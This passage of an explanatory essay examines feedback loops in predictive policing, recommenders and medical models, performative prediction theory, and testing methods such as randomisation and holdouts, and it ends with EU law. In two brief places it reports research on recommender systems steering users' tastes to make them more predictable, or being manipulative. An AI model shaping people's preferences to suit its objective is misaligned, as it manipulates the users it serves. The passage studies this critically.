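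Jadidinejad and colleagues call this Simpson's paradox, the term for a trend that holds in each group but reverses in the combined data. The label doesn't quite fit, since each model does better in one group. They found that a small group of items has far too much influence on the total.

The differences between these pairs of models are small, and the researchers picked the pairs to illustrate the point. Their comparison of all 104 models is better evidence. They measured how well the two tests agreed with Kendall's rank correlation, which can be converted into the percentage of model pairs that both tests put in the same order. For two models chosen at random, the ordinary test gives the same order as the random ratings about 81 per cent of the time on the Yahoo! data and 60 per cent on the coat data, compared with 50 per cent by chance. When the score counted only the top five items of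 each list, the ordinary test did no better than chance on the coat data.

One correction, weighting each rating by how rarely people had come across the item, raised agreement only to 82 and 61 per cent. Another, scoring heavily rated and other items separately and then averaging by group size, raised it only to about 85 and 64. Jadidinejad and colleagues had to estimate exposure from the number of ratings, so a song that was well liked counted as one that the system had promoted.

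That also weakens their explanation. They blame the recommender that was running when the ratings were collected, but in the coat experiment the shoppers chose the 24 coats themselves. The results show that a test on selected data can rank models badly, but not how much a recommender contributed to the selection.

### A harmful model whose scores improve

In the patrol example, the forecast changes what police record but not the crime itself. Medical predictions can change the outcome, because doctors act on them. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage cancer patients and wants to treat fewer of them. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the speed of tumour growth, then treats only patients with a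 good forecast, those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the patients who benefit most.

Some invented numbers show what happens to the model's score. Let there be 100 patients of each type.

| | Slow tumours, alive at six months | Fast tumours, alive at six months | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before, everyone treated | 70 | 50 | 0.60 |
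| After, only slow tumours treated | 70 | 25 | 0.73 |

The score is the usual measure of how well a medical model separates patients. It is the chance that the model ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, with ties counting as half. It rises from 0.60 to 0.73 because 25 more patients with fast-growing tumours have died, as the model's ranking implied they would.

Checking the model's calibration, meaning how well its forecasts match the frequency of the outcome, would have revealed the problem. The model forecast 50 per cent survival for fast tumours, but only 25 per cent survived. Calibration also breaks when a model does good. If doctors give a heart drug to patients with a forecast risk of 30 per cent and only 15 per cent have a heart attack, the forecast was wrong because the treatment worked. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is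 well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for decisions, because it changed nothing.

The proofs cover a simple case with one yes-or-no patient characteristic and a hospital that treated everyone or no one before using the model. In simulations of this case, a model could harm patients while its score rose, even without extreme treatment effects. A high score on historical data, even from other hospitals, gives no assurance about a treatment policy based on the model.

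### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues give a general theory of such cases in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it aims to predict, and give traffic forecasts, crime maps and recommendations as examples. Ordinary learning theory assumes a fixed data distribution. They replace that distribution with a distribution map D, which assigns to each model θ the data distribution D(θ) that results from deploying it.

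A loss is a penalty for errors, such as the squared difference between forecast and outcome. When the model changes the data, "the model with the lowest loss" can mean two things.

- A model is *performatively optimal* if its average loss on its own data D(θ) is lower than any other model's loss on that other model's data.
- A model is *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower average loss on the data that the deployed model produced. Retraining on those data returns the same model.

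One of their examples shows the difference. People come in two types, and without any forecast the first type defaults on a loan with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.3. (Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin; the loans are only for illustration.) A lender forecasts 0.5 + θ for the first type and 0.5 − θ for the second. A forecast above 50 per cent raises the true probability of default, because it brings a higher interest rate, and a forecast below 50 per cent lowers it. For the first type the probability becomes:

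0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2 × θ

A lender who trains on the old data gets θ = 0.2 and forecasts that 70 per cent will default. After deployment 74 per cent default, so retraining gives θ = 0.24, and then 74.8 per cent default. The forecasts settle at the stable model, θ = 0.25, where the forecast of 75 per cent matches the share who default.

The optimal model has θ = 0.33. It forecasts an 83 per cent default rate, but only 77 per cent default, an error of nearly 7 points. Its average squared error is still lower, at 0.183 against 0.188, because pushing people further towards one outcome has made them easier to predict. A model can therefore be optimal in this theory without its forecasts being true or good for the borrowers. Krueger and colleagues worried that recommenders have the same incentive to make people more predictable.

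### When does retraining settle?

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges on a single stable model if:

ε < γ/β

- ε is the sensitivity, or how far the data move when the model's parameters move by one unit.
- γ is the strong convexity of the loss, or how steeply the loss curves upwards on either side of the best parameters. A high value means the data pin the best model down firmly.
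- β is the smoothness of the loss, a limit on how fast its slope can change when the data or the parameters change.

A change in the model moves the data by at most ε times as much, and a change in the data moves the best model by at most β/γ times as much. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is below 1, the distance shrinks towards zero with repeated retraining.

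When an app forecasts a long delay on a road, drivers stay away and the delay is shorter. For squared error γ/β is 1, so the sensitivity has to be below 1 for retraining to settle. If the real delay is 40 minutes minus half the forecast, the sensitivity is 0.5. Starting from a forecast of 20 minutes, retraining gives 30, 25, 27.5 and 26.25, and settles at about 26.7. If the real delay is 40 minutes minus 1.2 times the forecast, the sensitivity is 1.2. Retraining from 20 minutes then gives 16, 20.8, 15.0 and 22.0, and the swings keep widening.

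The same condition applies to the two-district example. Under the proportional rule the sensitivity is 1, so the system has no tendency to move from one split to another. Under the steeper rule, a small error in a split near 50 per cent grows 1.2-fold each round. If residents of each district also report as many incidents as one officer on full-time patrol would discover, the sensitivity under the proportional rule drops to a third, and A's share goes from 60 to 53.3 to 51.1 per cent over two rounds.

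Retraining may also never settle on a stable model. Suppose a clinic gives a drug to patients whose forecast risk exceeds 20 per cent, and the drug cuts their risk from 30 to 15 per cent. The next model, trained without information on who took the drug, learns that these patients have a risk of 15 per cent, so the clinic stops treating them. The year after, the model learns 30 per cent again, and treatment resumes. Each model would pass a test on held-out records from its own training year. Perdomo and colleagues include a simplified version of this case, in which the best model alternates forever. The theorem excludes it because a tiny change in the forecast can cause a large change in outcomes when it crosses the threshold. Schools and hospitals often use such thresholds, so the exclusion matters in practice.

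### Stable and wrong

The Oakland urn shows that a stable answer can be wrong. With one discovered incident for every reported one, A's share of patrols levelled off at 59.9 per cent, although A had 56.7 per cent of the crime. That level is performatively stable, meaning that the forecast matches the records its own patrols produce. If the department had started with equal patrols, the first round of records would have put A at exactly 56.7 per cent, and retraining would then have moved the estimate to 58.9, 59.6 and finally 59.9.

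A stable model can perform badly even by the theory's own measure of loss. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) construct a problem where retraining converges on the worst possible model. As an illustration, suppose a bus company chooses the size of its timetable, θ, where 1 is a full service. Demand is 0.7 × θ, because fewer people ride when there are fewer buses. Profit is θ times demand, minus running costs of θ²/2.

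A full timetable earns 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. But a manager who treats the observed demand of 0.7 as fixed calculates that the best timetable is 0.7 of a full one. After that cut, demand falls to 0.49, and so does the best timetable calculated from the new data. Each cut is the right response to the latest figures, but the company shrinks towards no buses and no profit. The sensitivity is 0.7, below the limit of 1, so retraining converges, as the theorem guarantees. Miller and colleagues show that in this problem, retraining leads to the worst outcome whenever the sensitivity is between half the limit and the limit.

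A system can pass calibration tests on many subgroups and still be in a runaway feedback loop. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster can always find forecasts that match the frequency of outcomes in any specified collection of subgroups, however the forecasts influence those outcomes. This makes a calibration test less informative, because a forecaster can pass it even when its own forecasts are changing the outcomes.

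The same paper gives an extreme case in which an event's probability is always one percentage point closer to 50 per cent than the forecast. A forecaster who says 50 per cent half the time and very slightly more the other half passes every reasonable calibration test. Yet these forecasts explain none of the variation in outcomes, and their average error of 0.25 is nearly the highest possible. Always forecasting 0 would give an error of 0.01, because the event would then happen only 1 per cent of the time. An observer with only the first forecaster's data would see well-calibrated forecasts of an unpredictable event and have no reason to suspect that the forecasts had made it unpredictable.

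### What later work adds

Much of the later theory concerns reaching a stable point more reliably. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows that retraining on data from several earlier rounds, instead of only the latest, converges for a broader class of problems. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) reviews many such variants, including one designed to protect under-represented groups while the model settles. It also warns that some methods may favour models whose data vary less, which can increase bias.

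In the Oakland example, a faster method would only reach 59.9 per cent sooner.

*Performative Risk Control* (2025) aims to keep loss within a limit rather than to make the system settle down. The operator sets a maximum average loss, and the method looks for the most aggressive decision threshold that stays within it even as deployment shifts the data. This suits a bank that can observe every default among its borrowers. It would not help the patrol department, because the loss on its records is small throughout.

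*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) relates performative prediction to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. Loan applicants who change their finances to suit a credit model are an example of both. But the survey stresses that performative prediction is broader, since a traffic forecast can cause congestion on a route without anyone trying to game it.

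The 2020 framework also assumes that the data depend only on the current model, so deploying the same model twice must produce the same data. In practice, earlier models often still affect what people do. In the experiment on X, users who had followed activists under the ranked feed kept seeing those activists' posts after switching the feed off. Some later theory lets the data depend on earlier deployments, but the simple condition for convergence doesn't cover such cases.

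### Four limits of a single validation

A one-time validation can mislead for four reasons, and a larger sample fixes none of them. In the two-district example, a million records would give an estimate of 60 per cent for district A's share of crime, with a margin of error of a tenth of a point, but the true share would still be 50 per cent.

When records are biased, the test data contain the same errors as the training data, so a model that reproduces the errors scores well. This can happen without a feedback loop. The Bogotá forecasts were wrong before any patrol had acted on them, because some districts report a smaller share of their crime.

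A test can also cover too short a period. In the two-district example, the forecast was 10 points from the truth in the first month and 39 in the tenth. In the Baltimore simulation, the ranking of patrol methods changed between the first day and the last. A longer test only helps if the comparison can detect the build-up, and the Los Angeles trial's daily alternation cancelled it out. Recommender researchers have barely begun to test for this build-up. Stoecker and colleagues searched for methods of reducing bias that had been tested over several rounds of retraining or on live users, and found 24 studies among 347 records, though many of the others were excluded because they were about something else. They cite simulations in which a method succeeded at first and then failed as retraining continued.

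A small pilot can miss effects that appear only when many people use a system. Suppose a main road takes 30 minutes, and a side road takes 20 minutes when empty plus one minute for every 50 cars. If a pilot of a navigation app sends 100 drivers down the side road, the trip takes 22 minutes and they each save 8. When 1,000 drivers use the app, the side road takes 40 minutes and they each lose 10. Running the pilot for a year, or repeating it with a different 100 drivers, would still show an 8-minute saving. A recommender pilot on 1 per cent of users has the same weakness, because video makers won't change what they produce for so small an audience.

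Finally, conditions may change after the test for reasons other than the system's own effects. Burglars find new targets, a town builds a shopping centre, or the vendor changes the software. Los Angeles tested a version of PredPol with one year of data, and a later audit found that the city was using ten years. Operators usually monitor accuracy to catch such changes, and retrain the system when accuracy falls. But as the heart drug example shows, accuracy can also fall because the system is working, and retraining would then undo the benefit.

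These limits can occur together, and different limits may produce the same symptom. A drop in recorded burglaries could mean that patrols deter burglars, that residents have stopped calling, or that burglary has fallen everywhere. A department would need to respond differently in each case.

### Guarantees that depend on a model of the world

Some AI safety researchers want to replace testing with proof, at least for dangerous systems. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that such a system should come with a quantitative guarantee built from three parts:

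1. A world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings.
2. A safety specification, which defines which effects are acceptable.
3. A verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts a bound on the chance that it doesn't.

They criticize ordinary testing on similar grounds. A self-driving car that covers a million miles without an accident probably has an accident rate below one per million miles, but only while conditions stay the same. They cite evidence that human drivers may drive more aggressively around such cars once they get used to them. The car's own arrival would then make its safety record out of date. They also say designers should assume that using powerful AI will itself create unprecedented situations.

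A proof avoids some of these problems because it can cover situations that no tester thought to try, but it can still rest on a wrong model of the world. Suppose the patrol department wants a guarantee that A's share of patrols will always be within 5 percentage points of its share of crime. In the department's world model, a district's share of crime equals its share of last month's records. A verifier can then prove the guarantee for the steeper patrol rule, whatever the starting split, because the rule never moves a district's share of patrols more than about 4.1 points from its share of records. The proof is valid, but the model is wrong, and after ten months A has half the crime and 92 per cent of the patrols.

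Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee depends on the accuracy of its world model, and they give a formula that allows for errors. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step (a different ε from the sensitivity above), a proven property holds in the real world for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.0001 and 1,000 steps, the bound is 90 per cent. If people adapt to the system halfway through and ε rises to 0.001, the bound falls to 58 per cent. The formula is correct, but it needs a value of ε that holds for the whole period, and in a feedback loop a value measured before deployment may not.

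Mistakes in a world model are hard to catch by checking that it is well formed. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) tested models of games that language models had written in a formal language. An automatic audit passed 134 of the 135 game models, but only 28 exactly matched the reference version. The language models tended to add structure that the game didn't have, such as an extra level of bidding. According to the study, a correct planner can't compensate for such errors, because it calculates safety from the model rather than the actual situation. These were small, tidy games, so a city would presumably be harder to model correctly.

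### Can the world model include the system's own effects?

Supporters can reasonably reply that a world model can also describe the system's own influence. Dalrymple and colleagues' definition requires the model to cover all the system's future effects that matter to the specification, and to err on the side of caution where feasible. The department's world model fails this requirement, so by their standard the department never had a guarantee.

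A better model would treat discoveries as depending on crime, patrols and how hard officers look. If officers look equally hard in both districts, the weighting behind Ensign and colleagues' repair would recover the true 50/50 split.

Usually nobody knows how hard officers look for crime. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people with a set of possible behaviours instead of a single prediction, and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. Suppose the model allows officers in A to find between one and two times as many offences as officers elsewhere, for the same amount of crime and patrol. The records are then consistent with A having anywhere from 33 to 50 per cent of the crime. No patrol split is within 5 points of both 33 and 50 per cent, so the verifier can't certify any. This result is correct and much better than the false guarantee, but it leaves the department with no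 approved way to patrol. To get one, the department would have to measure how officers search or accept a weaker guarantee.

It would also need to account for how many crimes patrols deter and whether residents call less when they distrust the police. A recommender would need a model of how people's tastes respond to what they see, and the experiments on real platforms haven't established even how large that response is over a year. Even on simulated logs, Carroll and colleagues' estimate of it overrated the most manipulative system. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists verifiable models of how AI systems affect their environment as a research aim and says they remain challenging to construct. Engineers can build such models for aircraft controllers, whose surroundings are known and don't react to a forecast.

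Dalrymple and colleagues give two answers to the objection that the world is too complex to model. The first is that any approach to safety rests on assumptions, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This seems right, and it would have been useful in predictive policing, where buyers could easily overlook the assumption that recorded crime is the same as actual crime. The second is that if an AI system can plan well enough to be dangerous, a sufficiently accurate model of the world must be possible. That argument is about powerful planners. PredPol did not plan, and a patrol loop does harm because its model of the world is poor, so the harm is not evidence that a good model is available.

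A guarantee can also change people's behaviour. If pedestrians learn that a car will certainly stop for them, more of them will step out in front of it, and the world model will no longer match real traffic. The model would have to include people's response to the guarantee as well as to the car. In Perdomo and colleagues' terms, the designers would be looking for a guarantee that stays true after everyone has reacted to it.

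Recent proposals aim to keep the world model current. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that refine their model as they act, measure its error and detect when they depart from their intended behavior. *Reduced-Order Models* (2026), which is about physical systems, favors a model that has a modest range and reliably rejects queries outside it over one that is more accurate on average but has no such limit. Dalrymple and colleagues want people to be able to monitor the world model while the system runs.

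All of these depend on comparing the model's predictions with what happened. Yu (2026) warns in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, that errors in feedback can persist through a model's updates and that accurate prediction alone doesn't establish safety. A monitor that compared the patrol forecasts with the department's records would have found an error of about 4 points or less every month and raised no alarm. To detect the problem, it would have needed some data that the patrols had not influenced.

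## What kind of testing still works once a system has influence?

To test a system already in use, an operator needs some data that the system did not shape. The most direct way to get it is to make a few of the system's choices at random.

### Letting chance make some of the choices

In randomised exploration, an operator chooses a small share of recommended items or patrol locations at random. The results show how accurate the model's predictions are for items or places it would otherwise pass over.

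Suppose a site makes a million recommendations a day from a catalogue of 1,000 items. Users click on 10 per cent of the items the model picks and on 2 per cent of items drawn at random. The table shows how many clicks the site would lose over 30 days of exploration, and the standard error of the results.

| Share of recommendations drawn at random | Clicks lost | Error in one item's click rate | Error in the average click rate of the catalogue |
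|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.08% | 2.6 points | 0.08 points |
| 1% | 0.8% | 0.8 points | 0.03 points |
| 10% | 8% | 0.3 points | 0.01 points |

Choosing 0.1 per cent of showings at random is enough to check the model as a whole. If the model predicts an average click rate of 0.5 per cent for the catalogue and the true figure is 2 per cent, the random showings will reveal the error within days. The same share is too small to estimate the click rate of a single item, because the error is larger than the click rate itself. Halving that error takes four times as many random showings and so loses four times as many clicks.

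Jadidinejad and colleagues object that users won't tolerate a stream of random, irrelevant items. That is a good argument against a fully random feed, but if only 1 per cent of recommendations are random, someone who sees 100 a day gets one random item. A site could make the random items more relevant by drawing them only from the few hundred candidates that pass its first rough selection, but items that never become candidates would then stay untested.

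Random testing is much less practical for patrols. Judging by the share of land that the 20 flagged squares covered, even the smallest division in the Los Angeles trial had about 1,500 squares. If the department chose one of its 20 squares at random each day shift, each square in the division would get a random visit about once in four years. At the rate Jabri measured, 1,500 random visits would add about one traffic incident to the records. Officers who stayed longer would find more, but a department could realistically use random visits to learn only about whole districts, not individual blocks.

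Random patrols are also harder to justify than random recommendations. Someone who dislikes a random film can scroll past it, but officers may stop and search a resident whose street was chosen at random, and a street with known burglaries loses a patrol that day. Random assignment does spread police attention more evenly than a model that keeps sending officers to the same blocks. Like the urn repair, though, it can't correct for differences in how hard officers search once they arrive.

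A department could instead randomise within the list. The software would flag 25 squares and a draw would pick the 20 that officers visit. Only flagged squares would get extra police, and the five unvisited ones would show what happens without a patrol. With the crime rates Jabri measured, a department would need about 2,700 shifts to detect the drop in serious crime reliably. That is more than seven years of day shifts in one division, or about four and a half months across 20 divisions. This design measures how patrols change the records, but it provides no data on squares that the software never flags.

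### Weighting the log by the chance of exposure

A site that has logged the chance of each recommendation can use inverse-probability weights, the method behind the urn repair, to estimate how a new model would perform without launching it. Suppose the site shows film A to a random 90 per cent of visitors and film B to the rest. Of 1,000 visitors, 100 see B and 60 of them click. To estimate how a model that always shows B would do, an engineer counts each click on B ten times, because B had a one in ten chance of being shown. The estimate is 600 clicks per 1,000 visitors.

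If B's chance had been one in a thousand, about one visitor would have seen it, and a click would count 1,000 times. The estimate would then be 0 or 100 per cent, depending on whether that visitor clicked. If B's chance had been zero, the log would contain no clicks on B to weight. The urn repair fails with PredPol's fixed list for the same reason. Jadidinejad and colleagues add that most public datasets contain no random showings, so researchers have to estimate the chances, and a few bad estimates can dominate the result.

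Krauth and colleagues extend this weighting to a recommender that retrains repeatedly. Their method, causal adjustment for feedback loops, weights each rating by the inverse of the probability that the previous version of the model recommended that item to that user. The platform doesn't have to estimate this probability, because its own model set it.

Many recommenders never show a user the same item twice, so the chance drops to zero after the first showing. The method fills that gap with the user's rating from the time when the item did have a chance. Krauth and colleagues prove that this works under three conditions:

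- A user would rate an item the same way at any time.
- Showing an item to one user doesn't change how other users rate things at that moment.
- Every item had some chance of reaching every user at least once.

The last condition fails if a site always shows the leading film, and the first fails if the site changes its users' tastes. Krauth and colleagues note that engineers could include changing tastes in the model, but the correction would then depend on how accurately they model those changes.

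In two simulated worlds, the corrected recommender predicted ratings of random items more accurately than the uncorrected one did. A copy trained on random data still did better than the corrected one in most comparisons. On another simulated benchmark, with 3,000 users and 1,000 items, the mean squared error was 2.00 without a correction, 1.90 with the best earlier correction and 1.82 with the new one.

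That benchmark suits the method because it includes more exploration than any commercial feed would allow. Each of the top 100 items was only ten times as likely to be recommended as each of the other 900, so nearly half of all recommendations went to items outside the top 100. With less exploration, the weights become more extreme. The correction also made users' recommendations more alike in one of the two simulated worlds, as did learning from random data. This is expected because the method is designed to estimate what the model would have learned from random data, including any tendency to recommend similar items to different users.

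### Keeping some users outside the loop

Weighting corrects the log but doesn't measure how the recommender has affected people. To measure this, a platform can keep a long-lived holdout group, a random set of users who get a feed from outside the loop for a year or more. Any effect then builds up only among the other users, so comparing the two groups can detect it. The comparison between alternating maps in Los Angeles could not detect such an effect.

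If an effect grew by 0.01 standard deviations a week, the seven-week experiment on X would usually have missed it. A holdout of the same size would probably need 11 weeks to detect it, and after a year the effect would be 13 times the standard error.

A holdout test depends on which model makes the holdout group's recommendations. If engineers freeze the old model, it falls behind as new items arrive, and the comparison mixes the effect of the loop with the effect of an outdated model. If the holdout group shares the main model, its recommendations are based on everyone else's clicks. Researchers call this second problem symbiosis bias, and one of the 24 studies in Stoecker and colleagues' review covers test designs that reduce it.

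A cleaner design repeats Krauth and colleagues' simulation on a real site. It uses one small group of users for a model that learns from random showings and another group of the same size for a model that learns from its own recommendations. Both models should learn from the same number of showings, or the one with more data will look better for that reason alone.

Holdouts still have weaknesses. Long-standing users bring habits from years of earlier recommendations, so it is better to assign people to the holdout when they sign up. Those who dislike the holdout feed may leave, and the ones who stay will differ from the comparison group. The platform should keep people who leave in its results and ask some of them why they left. A small holdout also can't measure effects that reach everyone on the platform.

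### Assigning whole districts or communities

Researchers can detect effects on everyone in a place by randomising whole places. A city might give patrol software to ten police divisions for two years and withhold it from ten others. A platform could randomise countries, or communities of users who mostly follow one another, so that the people who make the posts also respond to the new ranking.

When a trial compares whole police divisions, the number of divisions limits its precision, however many people live in them. For example, if year-to-year changes in recorded crime have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points across divisions, a trial with ten divisions on each side has a standard error of 3.6 points for the difference. It can reliably detect only gaps of about 10 points or more. A loop that raised records by 1 per cent a week would be obvious, but one that raised them by 5 per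 cent in a year would probably go unnoticed. Even with 20 divisions on each side, the smallest gap the trial could reliably detect would be about 7 points.

A difference in recorded crime is also ambiguous, since it could mean more crime or more recording. The department could get a clearer answer by running the software in the comparison divisions too, refitting it every night without issuing a map. If the issued forecasts narrowed to fewer squares over the two years and the unissued ones didn't, the patrols would be the likely cause. This comparison wouldn't require knowing the true amount of crime, but a narrower forecast isn't necessarily a worse one.

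A trial has to run longer than the period of past records the model trains on. If that period is 365 days, the model trains entirely on records from its own time in use only after a year. If it is ten years, as the Los Angeles audit found, a two-year trial would cover only a fifth of it. The comparison divisions would have to go without the software for the whole trial, and their commanders may object or copy their neighbours' maps. The Shreveport trial compared districts, but it covered property crime, where an amplifying loop is unlikely.

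### Measures that the system doesn't feed

A city can use victimisation surveys to correct its records for crimes that nobody reported. In the earlier example, police recorded 20 crimes in district X and 30 in district Y, and the reporting rates were 20 and 50 per cent. Dividing the records by these rates gives the true totals of 100 and 60 crimes. If the survey's rates were wrong by 4 points up or down, the estimate would lie between 83 and 125 for X and between 56 and 65 for Y, so X would still have the higher estimate.

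Victim surveys are too coarse to check individual squares. If 10 per cent of people have been victims in the past six months, interviewing 1,400 people in each of two districts gives each district's share of their combined crime with a standard error of about 3 percentage points. A square the size of a city block may have only 100 residents, so even if everyone answered, the survey would find only about ten victims.

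The surveys also miss drug possession, which has no victim to interview. A survey of drug use, like the one in the Oakland study, fills the gap only as far as people admit to using drugs. People who distrust the police may also refuse a government survey, which would hide crime in the same places where few people call for help. Hospital records can fill some gaps because they include stab wounds that nobody reported to the police. Insurance claims for stolen cars are less independent of police records than they look, because insurers often want a police report before they pay.

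National crime-reporting rates are a poor substitute for local ones. Semsar and colleagues calculated their 40 per cent reporting rate by applying national rates for each type of crime to the mix of crimes in Baltimore. They used it for every neighbourhood, so the simulation couldn't show what happens where residents report crime less often.

Platforms can ask users whether a post was worth their time instead of inferring it from clicks. The main problem is that the people who reply may not represent all users. If half the users are satisfied, and 8 per cent of those reply but only 2 per cent of the dissatisfied do, the survey will show 80 per cent satisfaction. That figure will also rise when dissatisfied users leave. Platforms can reduce both errors by drawing a fixed sample of users at sign-up and interviewing them later, including those who have left. This doesn't solve the problem that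 recommendations may have changed what satisfies people.

A measure stops being an independent check on a system once the system is trained on it. If a platform trains its ranking on survey answers, the ranking will learn to favor posts that get good answers, and the operator will need another measure to check the survey. Operators should therefore keep at least one measure out of training.

### Simulation before deployment

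All of these methods except weighting old logs need a system in use or people to survey. Simulation can be done earlier, and Semsar and colleagues recommend that police and residents use it together before a city adopts patrol software. They say Baltimore's police began using such software without a prior evaluation.

Their own results depended heavily on assumptions, so a more modest use of simulation is to find out which assumptions matter. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for this. A developer enters the design choices, a fairness criterion, and a model of how people respond, with a range of values for anything unknown. The tool simulates each combination many times and ranks the choices and unknowns by their effect on fairness over time.

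Their main example is a bank that approves extra loans for a group with lower credit scores to equalize approval rates at launch. If more people in that group default, the group's scores fall faster, and rejected applicants who apply elsewhere lose points for each credit check. So the model can pass the fairness test at launch and fail it later. She and colleagues also applied the tool to opioid risk scores and predictive policing.

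They argue that the model of people's responses needn't be accurate, because the aim is to learn what matters rather than what will happen. That is right only if the ranges tested include the true values. A range of 5 to 50 per cent for the daily chance of an extra record in a flagged square would include Lum and Isaac's 20 per cent, but Jabri's 0.08 per cent would fall far below it. The ranking would also be wrong if the model left out deterrence. The tool repeats each simulation until the average settles to within 5 per cent, but that makes the result precise only for the simulated world.

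Simulation used this way can help a department decide what to measure. Suppose residents report 40 per cent of crimes and patrols prevent 10 per cent. The loop then amplifies, by the formula for patrols that deter, if a patrol finds more than about 7 per cent of crimes, and dampens if it finds fewer. The earlier figure from the Baltimore simulation, 50 per cent, is above that threshold, and the figure from Bogotá, about 3 per cent, is below it. A department that knew this would spend its first months measuring what share of crimes its patrols find, and could decide later which forecasting formula to buy.

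### Repeated checks with a trigger

Repeating a test helps only if the system being tested doesn't influence the measure, because averaging reduces random error but not bias. In the example of two districts with equal crime, averaging ten monthly checks against police records would cut a random error of 3 points to about 1, but the records would still depend on where police patrolled.

Suppose the department had an independent estimate of each district's share of crime, with a standard error of 3 points, and checked the software's forecasts against it every six months. In month 6 the software's forecast for A was 73 per cent, while the true share was 50 per cent, so the first check would reveal the error.

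The department should set the rule for withdrawing the software before it has a result to defend. If the rule is to withdraw it whenever the forecast and the estimate differ by more than 5 points, even a perfect forecast has a 63 per cent chance of failing at least one of ten checks. Requiring two failures in a row cuts that to about 7 per cent, but leaves a bad forecast in use for six more months. The rule also needs someone with the authority to act on it, preferably not the person who bought the software.

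Switching the system off doesn't undo its effects, as the experiment on X showed. A police database keeps every record that patrols added, so a replacement fitted to the same database inherits the error. The plan should therefore specify which data a replacement may use. It should also require the department to keep its forecasts and patrol logs, which many former PredPol customers could no longer supply.

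### How often researchers test over several rounds

Few published fixes for recommenders have been tested over long periods. Of the 24 studies that Stoecker and colleagues found, 14 used only simulations and ten involved live users. Seven of those ten measured only performance, such as clicks, which doesn't show whether the fix made the recommendations less biased. Only six of the 22 recommender studies measured both performance and fairness.

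The review also found no widely used simulator. When each team builds its own simulated users, nobody can tell whether one repair beat another because it was better or because it was tested on users who were easier to simulate well. Seventeen of the 24 studies had at least one author from industry, so companies are working on the problem, and they have the live users that academics lack.

### What European law requires

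Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems that keep learning after sale to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. They must also take suitable measures against any feedback loops. Article 10 requires checking the data for bias, especially where outputs influence later inputs.

Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, point out that Article 15 binds only high-risk systems. It requires consistent performance throughout a system's lifecycle but defines neither "consistent" nor "lifecycle". The missing definitions matter because the two-district forecast performed consistently against police records while it moved away from the truth. Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail. The European Commission asked for them by 30 April 2025, and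 a company that follows an approved standard can presume that it complies. Those standards will largely determine whether makers have to test against data that the system didn't shape.

The Act also allows a one-time assessment. Under Article 43, a system that keeps learning doesn't need another if its maker described the changes in advance and the system stays within them. PredPol's nightly refit, for example, could be such a change.

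Article 72 of the AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data after sale, for as long as the system is in use. According to a passage on the AI Act Explorer, a website that reproduces the law, the aim is to deal sooner with risks from systems that keep learning. The same passage exempts sensitive operational data held by police. If patrol logs count as sensitive, the maker of patrol software might never see the data that link forecasts to patrols and patrols to new records.

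Most of these duties are not yet in force for the systems in question. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026. According to the National Law Review, it moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for law enforcement, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, lists the monitoring duty for those products as already applying from 2 August 2026.

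The duties may not cover patrol forecasts even then. The Act's list of high-risk police uses mainly covers tools that assess people, such as their risk of offending or of becoming a victim, and doesn't name software that ranks squares on a map. The ban on individual crime prediction, in force since February 2025, doesn't cover such software either, because it forbids predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. The ban also allows tools that support a human assessment already based on objective facts about a crime. Ordinary recommenders aren't on the high-risk list, although systems meant to influence how people vote are.

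Another law, the Digital Services Act of 2022, requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks of their service at least once a year, and before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The assessment must cover the recommender's influence on matters such as elections, public health and children's wellbeing. The platforms must then act on the risks they find and pay for an independent audit each year.

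An annual duty suits a slow loop better than a single approval does, but the Act doesn't prescribe random exposure or holdout groups. A platform that assessed its recommender every year from its own click logs would repeat a biased test. The Act also requires large platforms to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling. Because users choose that feed, they aren't a reliable holdout group, as people who turn off personalisation probably differ from those who leave it on. Under Article 40, vetted researchers can request platform data and examine the logs independently. To learn what the recommender has changed, they would still need the platform to have randomised something.
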